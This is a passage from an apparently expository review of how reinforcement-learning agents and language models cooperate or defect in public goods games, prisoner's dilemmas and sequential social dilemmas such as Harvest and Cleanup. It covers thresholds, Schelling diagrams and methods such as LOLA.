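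Zheng and colleagues placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid and ran them until their behavior stabilized. The agents had a learning rate α of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate ε of 0.01. Each agent could observe only whether a majority, exactly half or a minority of its four neighbors had contributed in the previous round. Lasting cooperation appeared once r exceeded about 3.29, a per-capita return of 0.66.

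For comparison, the researchers ran a model in which agents imitate neighbors who earn more. Imitators needed an r of about 4.59, and just above that value only 13 per cent contributed. Contributors in this model survive in clusters, where they benefit from one another's contributions and free-riders can exploit only those at the edge. The contributing Q-learners were scattered across the grid rather than clustered.

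According to Zheng and colleagues, the Q-learners contribute because avoiding universal free-riding benefits them. At r = 3.29, an agent with one contributing neighbor earns 0.66 in that round by free-riding and 0.32 by contributing, but it earns nothing if everyone then free-rides. An agent that gives heavy weight to future rewards may therefore learn to contribute even when most of its neighbors do not.

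In support of this account, the researchers report that cooperation failed to emerge when agents learned too fast or gave too little weight to the future. But the cooperation could still have come from outdated estimates, as it did between memoryless learners. Xu and Zhao found that those learners, which could not reciprocate, also cooperated less when they gave less weight to the future.

Zheng and colleagues also let agents abstain and earn a fixed payoff of 1. Cooperation then appeared once r reached about 2.02, but free-riding is no longer dominant in this game, because a free-rider earns 0 when nobody contributes, less than an abstainer. Contributions fell as returns rose from r = 2.13 to r = 2.50, because agents wavered between free-riding and abstaining, which made them harder for their neighbors to predict. *Learning to play public good games* (2011), an earlier model of the game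 with abstention, attributed oscillations in play to randomness in the learning process.

### Taking turns to contribute

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, gave Q-learners more information and found that they cooperated at a still lower r. The agents played on a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two agents. Each link joined an agent and its four neighbors on a grid, so each agent belonged to five groups. An agent chose separately in each group, knowing its own last action there and how many of the other four members had contributed. It learned only from the game it had started itself, but applied what it learned in all five.

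The learning parameters were the same as in Zheng and colleagues' study. After 10 billion preliminary steps, the cooperation rate fell into three ranges:

| Per-capita return r/n | Equivalent r | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.53 | Below 2.67 | Almost none |
| About 0.53 to 0.80 | 2.67 to 4.02 | Medium: about 47 per cent at r/n = 0.72 |
| Above about 0.80 | Above 4.02 | High |

Both transitions occur where free-riding is still dominant in a single round. Li and colleagues explain the first by showing when two members of a group can profitably take turns. Suppose that one of them contributes in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, while everyone else free-rides. The member whose turn it is pays 1 and gets r/n back, then gets r/n for free in the next round. If it skips its turn and contributions stop, it earns nothing from then on. Ignoring exploration, taking the turn is worthwhile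 when

(r/n − 1) + γ × (r/n) ≥ 0, or r/n ≥ 1/(1 + γ).

With γ = 0, the threshold is 1, the point at which free-riding stops being dominant. With γ = 0.9, it falls to 0.526. Li and colleagues' full formula, which allows for exploration, gives 0.531, close to the 0.533 in their simulations. The formula also matched the point at which cooperation appeared when they varied γ and ε. This is much stronger evidence of reciprocity than a finding that patient agents cooperate more, because the explanation predicts the threshold itself. By the same formula, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the required return to 0.58, because accidental actions interrupt the turn-taking.

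In the middle range, agents that contributed often and agents that contributed rarely alternated like the squares of a chessboard. At r/n = 0.72, the two kinds contributed in about 58 and 36 per cent of the games they started. The pattern was visible only in averages over many rounds. It resembles the game of chicken, because agents tend to contribute less when their neighbors contribute a lot.

Li and colleagues call both transitions abrupt in their abstract, but they conclude from their analysis that the first is continuous, with cooperation growing gradually from zero. The second is less well understood. They inferred its position by comparing grids with odd and even numbers of agents, and they have no formula for it.

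The studies differ in several ways besides the learning rule, so the table below does not isolate the effect of any one choice.

| Learners in groups of five | Information used | r at which cooperation begins | r/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and MAPPO (Yang and colleagues) | Own last action; contributors in the group and on the grid | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Q-learning (Zheng and colleagues) | Whether most neighbors contributed | 3.29 | 0.66 |
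| Q-learning (Li and colleagues) | Own last action; exact number of other contributors | 2.67 | 0.53 |
| Imitation (all three studies) | Payoffs and actions of neighbors | 3.7 to 4.8 | 0.74 to 0.96 |

The Q-learners with the most detailed information about their group started cooperating at the lowest return. But Li and colleagues' agents contributed almost nothing until the return r reached 2.67, although players with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 could sustain full contribution from r = 1.09. The agents cooperated more than the one-shot game predicts, but much less than players would in the best repeated-game equilibrium.

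### When all agents share one policy

Training a separate policy for each agent takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train a single policy that all the agents share. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how exploration affects such agents. Each of their 900 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with each of its four neighbors, choosing one action for all four games. A single deep Q-network learned from all the agents' experience.

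The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so defection was dominant, always earning D more per game than cooperation. The researchers varied D from 0.10 to 0.40. A two-player public goods game with the same ratio of private cost to partner's benefit would have a per-capita return of 0.92 at D = 0.10 and 0.78 at D = 0.40.

The agents learned for 95,000 steps while the exploration temperature gradually fell. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed low temperature, averaging over 30 runs. More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards. The largest D at which at least 55 per cent of actions were cooperative also fell steadily as exploration increased. Exploration during measurement was the same in every condition, so random actions at that stage cannot explain the difference.

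Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to combine experience from agents in different situations and at different stages of training. As exploration increased, the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Cooperation became much less sensitive to exploration when the agents could also observe the current temperature and the progress of training, which supports this explanation.

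In their other test, which is harder to interpret, they divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. They argue that this eased the collapse, but these agents cooperated so much less overall that the researchers lowered the criterion for cooperation from 55 to 15 per cent. Grouping made cooperation less sensitive to exploration at high exploration rates, but it did not produce more cooperation than the single network. The single network may have helped agents to cooperate by changing all their behavior at once, as a shared table did for Bertrand and colleagues' pairs.

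But agents that share a policy can still free-ride. Yang and colleagues' MAPPO agents, which also shared one policy, did so whenever r was below 5.

The network connecting the agents mattered less than Weng and Lee's abstract suggests. Cooperation on a random network with four neighbors per agent was almost the same as on the grid, although the abstract states that random networks eliminate cooperation. Cooperation was low at every level of exploration only on a small-world network, which has mostly local links and some long-distance ones.

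### Unknown multipliers and thresholds

In a well-mixed population, any agent can end up in a group with any other. If groups change every round, agents have little chance to reward or punish particular partners. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) uses Q-learners without states because the actions of a previous group are of little use in predicting those of the next. For such agents, the one-shot prediction is the right benchmark, provided they know the multiplier.

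An agent that doesn't know r should compare the average r with n. Suppose four players must choose without knowing whether r is 1.6 or 7, which are equally likely. The average is 4.3, so each unit contributed returns 1.075 on average to its contributor, and contributing is dominant for a selfish player who cares only about average payoffs. An observer who looked only at the rounds with r = 1.6 would wrongly count these contributions as a departure from self-interest.

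In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) tested whether reputation, intrinsic rewards and added agents meant to steer the others could promote cooperation among independent learners facing this kind of uncertainty. Combining these mechanisms brought the learners closer to optimal behavior in competitive games, especially when the combination included steering agents. In those games the multiplier is so low that free-riding is best for the group as well as for the individual, so this result does not show whether the mechanisms increase contributions in a social dilemma.

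A contribution threshold also changes the benchmark. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group that misses its target may suffer a disaster, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that this risk can turn a defection trap into a coordination problem. Suppose each player can contribute a fraction c of their endowment, and missing the target destroys whatever they have left with probability q. A player whose contribution would decide the outcome keeps 1 − c of the endowment by contributing and 1 − q on average by refusing, so contributing is better when q is larger than c. If q is smaller than c, free-riding is dominant.

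The average risk can be misleading when players face different risks. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) examines reinforcement learners, some of whom face a higher risk than others, in groups drawn from a population of 200. At least half of a group must contribute to reach the target. If c = 0.1 and the two risks are 0.35 and 0.05, for example, free-riding is dominant for the low-risk agents but not for the high-risk ones. If everyone faced the average risk of 0.2, all of them would have a reason to help reach the target. A contribution rate for the whole group would therefore combine two types of agents whose predicted behavior differs.

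### How little is known about group size

There is very little evidence on group size. Zheng et al., Li et al. and Yang et al. all used groups of five. Li et al. varied the total population, as did Weng and Lee, but each agent still had four neighbors, so a larger grid had more groups of the same size.

Simple arithmetic suggests that group size should affect learning even when it does not change the dominant action, because an agent learns whether to contribute by comparing noisy payoffs, and much of the noise comes from what the others do. The table shows an agent's gain from free-riding on one unit and the standard deviation of its payoff when each other agent contributes at random half the time.

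| Group | r/n | Gain from free-riding | Variation caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, r = 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| n = 100, r = 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| n = 100, r = 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.99 |

If r stays at 1.6, agents in the larger group should learn to free-ride more easily, because the gain is larger and the noise smaller. If the per-capita return stays at 0.40 instead, the gain is unchanged but the noise is almost six times as large, so an agent would need about 33 times as many rounds to detect the gain equally reliably. In an experiment of fixed length, large groups could therefore contribute more only because their members had not yet learned to free-ride.

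Li and colleagues' formula gives the opposite result for agents that take turns. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the required per-capita return rises from 0.53 in a group of five to 0.65 in a group of 100, because in a larger group some agent is more likely to disturb the pattern by exploring. The figure of 0.65 is only a rough indication, because the formula neglects many of the rounds in which agents explore, and such rounds are common in a group of 100.

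### Rewards that include more than the agent's own payoff

Some researchers encourage cooperation by changing the agents' rewards. Suppose that an agent values its own payoff plus w times the payoff of each other player. Contributing one unit changes its own payoff by −1 + r/n and gives r/n to each of the other n − 1 players. The agent gains by contributing when

−1 + r/n + w × (n − 1) × r/n ≥ 0,

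which gives

w ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For four players with r = 1.6, the threshold is 2.4/4.8 = 0.5, so an agent that values every other player's payoff at least half as much as its own has no incentive to free-ride. With five players and r = 4.4, the threshold is only 0.034.

The expression is the same as the discount factor needed for grim trigger. In both cases, the player compares its own net loss from contributing with a weighted benefit of (n − 1) × r/n. Here that benefit is what the player's contribution gives the others, while in the repeated game it is what the others' future contributions give the player.

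*SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of altering the reward. Its socially aware learner has a reward equal to (1 − v) times its own payoff plus v times the average payoff of all players, including itself. Contributing therefore raises the learner's reward when v is above (n − r)/(n − 1), or 0.8 in the four-player game. That threshold is equivalent to w = 0.5, because the average includes the learner's own payoff.

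In the prisoner's dilemma that Zhang and colleagues used, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the altered reward can change the type of game. Cooperating becomes the better reply to a defector once v reaches 0.4, but to a cooperator only at 0.8. Between these values, the agents are playing chicken. If they mix cooperation and defection, they may be following a new equilibrium rather than failing to learn the old one.

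The weight v also changes during learning. It rises when the agent earns more than the average and falls when it earns less, so an agent becomes more selfish when a selfish partner exploits it. In simulations, a practical version of the method achieved higher total payoffs than an earlier algorithm designed for the same purpose and reached a Nash equilibrium against selfish opponents.

Yang and colleagues used a more direct bonus. Each contributor in an agent's own group, including the agent itself, adds ζ/4 to the agent's reward. They set ζ = 3, so an agent gains an extra 0.75 by contributing. Contributing therefore changes its total reward by r − 5 + 0.75, and free-riding stops being dominant at r = 4.25 instead of 5. In their runs, all agents free-rode at r = 4.3 and all contributed at r = 4.4. The agents may have free-ridden at 4.3 because contributing earned only 0.05 more.

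They describe the bonus as promoting cooperation "without altering the original game structure". The bonus leaves the payoffs of the public goods game unchanged, but it changes the rewards the agents learn from, which determine their dominant action. At r = 4.4, agents contribute with the bonus and free-ride without it, in each case because that action earns a higher reward. Both results agree with the dominance prediction when it is based on the rewards the agents actually receive.

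Researchers can also build cooperation into the learners themselves. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) uses the standard four-player game with r = 1.6, but three of the players are learners modeled on people who contribute when others do, and the fourth learns to nudge them. Because those three are designed with a tendency to cooperate, the model can show how to increase contributions among conditional cooperators but not whether selfish learners would free-ride.

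## How is a prediction made for games with no single cooperative action?

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two actions is cooperation by definition, so the prediction follows from the payoffs alone. Many experiments instead use small video games in which agents walk around a grid, pick apples, clean a river or fire a beam at one another. None of these moves is cooperative in itself. A step forward may take an agent towards the last apple in a patch or away from it. Only the agent's behavior over hundreds of steps shows whether it leaves some apples in the patch or takes them all.

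For games with no single cooperative action, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applies the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, the rules by which agents choose their next actions from what they observe. A game is a sequential social dilemma if a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, played against each other, earn payoffs with the structure of a social dilemma. Researchers have to show by experiment that a game meets this definition before they can use a prediction as a yardstick. The InvestESG environment, for example, turned out to be hardly a dilemma with its default settings.

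### Building a payoff matrix from trained agents

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a measurable behavior that stands for defection, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and set two cut-off values. Policies below the lower value count as cooperative and policies above the higher one as defecting. Those in between belong to neither set.
2. Train agents under conditions that produce each kind of policy.
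3. Draw one policy for each player and let the two play a full episode. Two cooperators give an estimate of R and two defectors an estimate of P. A defector playing a cooperator gives T for the defector and S for the cooperator. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
4. Check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that there is greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. For example, two peaceful agents might collect 50 apples each, two aggressive agents 30 each, and an aggressive agent 70 while its peaceful rival collects 10. These payoffs pass every check and involve both greed and fear, so the choice between the two policies is a prisoner's dilemma. It would be chicken with only greed, or a stag hunt with only fear.

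### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. They measured defection by the number of shots per step in which both agents were present.

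The agents were independent deep Q-learners that trained for 40 million steps. They fired often when apples regrew slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and any later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

The researchers took cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short absences, and defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long absences. They then estimated a separate payoff matrix for each combination of apple delay and removal time. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the rest produced a prisoner's dilemma. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

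In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. A larger team bonus and a wider radius both led to more joint captures. Some wolves met first and hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt, so a researcher can't tell what theory predicts from the game's name alone.

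Changing the learners also changed how much they defected:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

The first row is the opposite of what the repeated prisoner's dilemma might lead one to expect, since patience makes cooperation possible in that game. In Gathering, an agent that removes its rival is rewarded only later, when it collects apples undisturbed, so Leibo and colleagues suggest that only a patient agent can learn to attack.

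They attribute the last row to how hard each policy is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A larger network therefore helps agents to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack, even when both games have a prisoner's dilemma matrix.

This complicates the use of such agents as stand-ins for rational players. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for DeepMind's website, suggests that trained agents can be thought of as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational actor of economics. But in Gathering, agents with smaller networks fired less than those with larger ones despite facing the same incentives, and some of their apparent cooperation was probably due to poor aim.

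### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots two curves, the payoff to a cooperator and the payoff to a defector, against the number of other players who cooperate. These payoffs are the quantities C(m + 1) and D(m) that Dawes compares in his definition of a social dilemma.

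The table gives invented payoffs for two games with five agents. In the harvesting game, a cooperator leaves some apples so that more will grow. In the cleaning game, a cooperator forgoes 2 apples by spending time cleaning a river that waters everyone's trees.

| Other cooperators | Harvesting: cooperate | Harvesting: defect | Cleaning: cooperate | Cleaning: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
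| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 8 |

The bottom row shows greed, since a defector earns more than a cooperator in both games when all four others cooperate. The top row shows fear, which exists only in the harvesting game, where a lone cooperator earns 1 but would have earned 3 by defecting. Defecting earns more in every row of that game, so it is the dominant choice, even though each of the five agents would earn 9 if all cooperated and only 3 if all defected.

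In the cleaning game, an agent earns more by cleaning if at most one other agent cleans, and more by free-riding if two or more others clean. Theory therefore predicts two cleaners and three free-riders, a cooperation rate of 40 per cent. A higher rate can raise or lower the group's total earnings, which are 31 with two cleaners, 34 with three and 30 with all five.

### Independent learners in Harvest and Cleanup

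Hughes and colleagues studied two games of these types, each with five agents. In Harvest, an apple is more likely to grow back if other apples are close by. With at least three apples within two steps, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing in each time step, so regrowth takes 20 time steps on average. With two apples nearby it takes 50, and with one it takes 200. With none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode.

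Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced a commons game of this kind in 2017. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) calls it Gathering, but it differs from the two-player Gathering described above. In that version, apples always grow back, so agents cannot destroy the supply.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and each episode starts with the river just too dirty for any apples to grow. Agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning.

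To draw the diagrams, Hughes and colleagues forced agents into each role. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. The curves showed that both games were dilemmas for these policies.

They then trained independent learners with a policy-gradient method, rewarding each agent only for its own results. These agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. Groups did better when the researchers changed the rewards to penalize inequality. In Cleanup, a penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to consistently do much of the cleaning.

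The selfish learners' failure is not clear evidence of rational defection, because they may have struggled to connect their actions with distant consequences. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the signal had worked by helping agents make that connection. The rules of Cleanup also give reason for doubt. If nobody cleans, everyone earns zero, so a lone cleaner cannot earn less, leaving fines aside. If it can eat even a few apples, it gains by cleaning. A group in which nobody cleans is then not in equilibrium, and its members have failed to learn a better response.

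### Recent results on the same games

Researchers now have standard versions of these environments. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games first released in 2021, includes Harvest and Cleanup. *SocialJax* (2025) offers a faster suite of sequential dilemmas and uses Schelling diagrams to show the payoffs to cooperators and defectors in its games.

Independent learners still overharvest. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten deep Q-learners in versions of Harvest built on Melting Pot. Without added social reward, the agents depleted the apples and increasingly fired at one another.

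In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on extended versions of Harvest and Cleanup, with each team made up of five copies of one model. They did not train the models in the games, but each agent kept notes over five trials on the same map, with up to 400 steps per trial. The agents also had to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste. In Harvest, every team ate the last apple before a trial ended, although the Claude Opus 5.5 team made the orchard last much longer than the others.

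Guo and colleagues drew their Schelling diagrams by giving some agents the goal of benefiting the whole group and others the goal of benefiting only themselves. Harvest showed both greed and fear. Cleanup showed greed but not fear, because a lone cooperator earned more than each agent did when everyone defected. Zero cleaning is therefore the wrong benchmark for this version of Cleanup, as it is in the numerical example.

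In one of Guo and colleagues' main results, the Claude agent did most of the cleaning in a team of five different models, while two others almost stopped. They conclude that it sustained the public good against its own interest, because it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. But a selfish agent would compare its earnings with what it could get by not cleaning in the same team. If the others would not have taken over, cleaning may have been its best reply. The diagram is only weak evidence for this, because the researchers drew it using a different model, GPT-6-Luna, with three runs for each team composition.

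In the mixed Harvest team, the same model stopped limiting its harvest. It wrote in its notes that the apples it left mostly went to others. This matches the diagram for Harvest, where defection brought a higher reward no matter how many others cooperated.

### When the agents are unequal

Using a single matrix means assuming that both players face the same payoffs. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, still define social dilemmas as symmetric two-player games. Demir and colleagues give each agent its own T, R, P and S, and require the dilemma conditions to hold for every agent.

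They illustrate the difference with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. For T, R, P and S respectively, the first prisoner serves 0, 1, 2 or 3 years and the second serves 5, 6, 7 or 8. If the second prisoner defects while the first cooperates, the defector serves five years and the victim three, so anyone comparing only their sentences would mistake the defector for the victim. Each prisoner still saves one year by defecting, whatever the other does, so a matrix of average payoffs would give the right prediction here.

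It can fail when the agents' incentives differ. Suppose two agents each have one token to keep or contribute, and every token contributed returns 0.7 to agent A and 1.1 to agent B.

| Payoff | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: defect on a contributor | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| R: both contribute | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| P: both defect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S: contribute alone | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

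Contributing is dominant for B, which gets back more than it puts in. The correct prediction is therefore that B contributes and A does not, a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. Using the average column would give the wrong prediction, that neither agent contributes, because the averaged payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The actual game is not a dilemma by Demir and colleagues' definition, since neither greed nor fear gives B a reason to defect.

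They therefore draw separate curves for each type of agent. In Coins, one of their test games, two agents of different colors collect colored coins. An agent earns a reward for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's color makes that agent lose more than the taker gains. In the unequal version, one agent earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 whenever the other takes one of its coins, while the other earns 0.5 and loses 1. Both types earned more by defecting. Independent learners took coins of either color, and their average return fell to zero. If both agents collect equally often and half their coins are the wrong color, their gains and losses cancel, because the first agent gains 1.5 per coin it takes and loses an average of 1.5 per coin the other takes, while the second gains and loses 0.5.

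Agents with the same incentive to defect did not all behave the same way. In a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5, the low earners fired at others more often, a difference that an average over all ten agents would not have shown.

### How the choice of policies shapes the prediction

Whether a game is a sequential social dilemma depends on the two sets of policies chosen for it, because a different choice can change the matrix. Of the studies above, Leibo and colleagues used policies from other versions of the game, Hughes and colleagues restricted what agents could do, and Guo and colleagues gave agents instructions. Each method can distort the payoffs. For example, a peaceful agent trained where apples are plentiful may do badly where they are scarce because it has never had to search for them. Its low score would then lower the estimate of S and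 make cooperation look riskier than it is for a competent agent.

A larger problem is that defection may be the better of two policies but not the best of all policies. Suppose Gathering also allows a retaliator, a policy that stays peaceful until its rival fires and then fires back. The table adds invented payoffs for the retaliator to the earlier example. Each entry is what the row player earns.

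| | Against peaceful | Against aggressive | Against retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Aggressive | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| Retaliator | 50 | 25 | 50 |

With only the first two policies, aggression is dominant. When the retaliator is added, an agent facing a retaliator earns 50 by staying peaceful and 35 by attacking. Two retaliators are therefore in equilibrium, and so are two aggressive agents. Agents have plenty of time to respond to each other in a 1,000-step episode, so it resembles a repeated game more than a single prisoner's dilemma. A matrix of two fixed types of behavior can leave out the conditional strategies that make cooperation an equilibrium.

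Researchers can reduce this risk by training a new policy to earn as much as possible against the existing ones, adding it to the matrix, and solving the larger game again. If the prediction changes, the first matrix was too small. Even if it does not change, training may have failed to find a better policy.

For simple enough games, researchers can work from the rules, without a sample of trained policies. Duque and colleagues analyzed a simplified InvestESG by calculating how a company's spending on climate mitigation changes its own expected capital and the total capital of all companies. There is a conflict when the spending lowers the company's own capital but raises the total. To make the calculation possible, they assumed that investors never move their money, that each investor backs a single company, and that no company has spent anything on mitigation before.

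### When a poor player looks cooperative

Even with a sound prediction, researchers need to measure how cooperative the learned policies are, and the proxies they use can lead them to mistake a lack of skill for restraint. One common measure for Harvest, sustainability, is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If a group strips the orchard at a steady pace by step 200, its score is about 100. A group that harvests carefully throughout a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, but so does a group that wanders and only occasionally runs into an apple. The total number of apples collected distinguishes the last two groups.

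When Demir and colleagues gave the agents in unequal Harvest an aversion to inequality, the low earners received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving. With half the group inactive, the apples lasted, and the high earners who collected them had a high sustainability score.

For Cleanup, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners, 1/(s₁² + … + s₅²), where each s is one agent's share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 2 if two agents each do half the cleaning. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean free-riding or an efficient division of labor. To distinguish these, the researchers looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning a lot and maintained their earnings, which suggests specialization. Four other models cleaned less and earned less, which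 suggests free-riding, and some agents wrote in their notes that they planned to rely on others.

Only the team of Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, showed a clear rise. In the first trial, its agents took an average of 324 of the 400 steps to clear their first piece of waste, compared with 63 in later trials. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents slowly learning to use the tools rather than to growing cooperation.

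## Do policy-gradient agents and trained language models defect?

In Yang and colleagues' grid environment, policy-gradient agents free-rode even though they could observe enough to punish free-riders. Such agents also tend to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. An ordinary policy-gradient agent does not account for its partner's learning, and agents that account for it often learn to reciprocate.

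Developers use the same family of methods to train language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and then to follow instructions. Unlike the agents described so far, a language model has usually been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma before it plays the game. Training a model on a dilemma's payoffs is therefore a different experiment from observing how an existing model plays.

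### Why treating the partner as fixed leads to defection

A policy-gradient agent adjusts its probability of cooperating in each state after estimating how a small change would affect its total payoff. An ordinary, or "naive", learner makes this estimate as if its partner's policy will stay the same.

This estimate does include retaliation, provided that the partner already retaliates. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and the partner responds only to the agent's last action. Cooperating costs the agent 1 in the current round, and a partner who cooperates is worth 2 more to it than one who defects. Let d be the amount by which the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round. Cooperating pays when

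2γd ≥ 1.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, d must be at least 0.56. A tit-for-tat partner has a d of 1, so a naive learner should learn to cooperate with it. But two untrained agents act almost at random regardless of the previous round, so d is close to 0 and both learn to cooperate less in every state.

The agents also have no incentive to become more responsive to a partner's last move. When the partner's policy is fixed and unresponsive, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whether the partner has just cooperated or defected. Tit-for-tat is valuable because it gives a learning partner a reason to cooperate, but the naive estimate omits that benefit.

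### Taking the partner's next update into account

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added the missing benefit in a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected payoffs. A naive agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

which is its own payoff after the partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that this step depends on θ₁, so the agent can look for a policy that makes the partner's next step a helpful one.

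In the example above, if an agent ignores its partner's last action, the partner loses 1 each time it cooperates, so its next update will reduce its cooperation. If the agent is instead 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, the partner gains 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.44 each time it cooperates. The partner's next update will then increase its cooperation, which benefits the agent.

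Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners learned to defect in every state of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while most pairs of LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat. The contrast also held when the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, LOLA pairs settled on the only equilibrium, choosing each side half the time. The method therefore does not simply push agents towards whatever is best for the pair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that tit-for-tat surprised the researchers, and that a 2022 successor shaped its opponents' learning without an explicit model of them.

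LOLA does not change the payoffs. Each agent still maximizes only its own payoff, defection is still dominant in a single round, and the repeated game has the same equilibria. LOLA changes only the sequence of policies the agents pass through as they learn, and therefore which equilibrium they reach. By contrast, the bonus that Yang and colleagues gave for contributions changed which action was dominant.

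Naive learning can also undo reciprocity that already exists. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) started pairs of agents with a policy of simulating the partner about 95 per cent of the time and then usually copying its choice. Naive and LOLA pairs both cooperated a great deal at first. The LOLA pairs kept simulating their partners almost every time, but the naive pairs did not. An agent gains little from simulating a partner that already cooperates, but if it simulates less often, the partner can learn to defect.

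### Training language models on a dilemma

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game, to make it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer.

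In the other two games, the players divide items that one of them may value more than the other. In Trust-and-Split, the players split ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand gets the higher value. The players exchange messages, and each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

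Asking for more always brings a player more coins, so asking for all ten is the dominant strategy. If both players do so, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If all the coins went to the player who valued them more, the average would be 50, and both players would earn more over time because the hands change from round to round. The third game, Split No-Comm, has several kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages.

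Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a policy-gradient method called GRPO, and rewarded each agent for its own payoff. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In all three games, the models' average payoff ended at the level two greedy players would get. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other honestly which hand they held and then asked for all the coins.

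In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began with a higher payoff than mutual defection provides and lost that advantage during training. The higher starting payoff is weak evidence for the cooperative priors that the researchers attribute to the models, because two players who choose at random average 2.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

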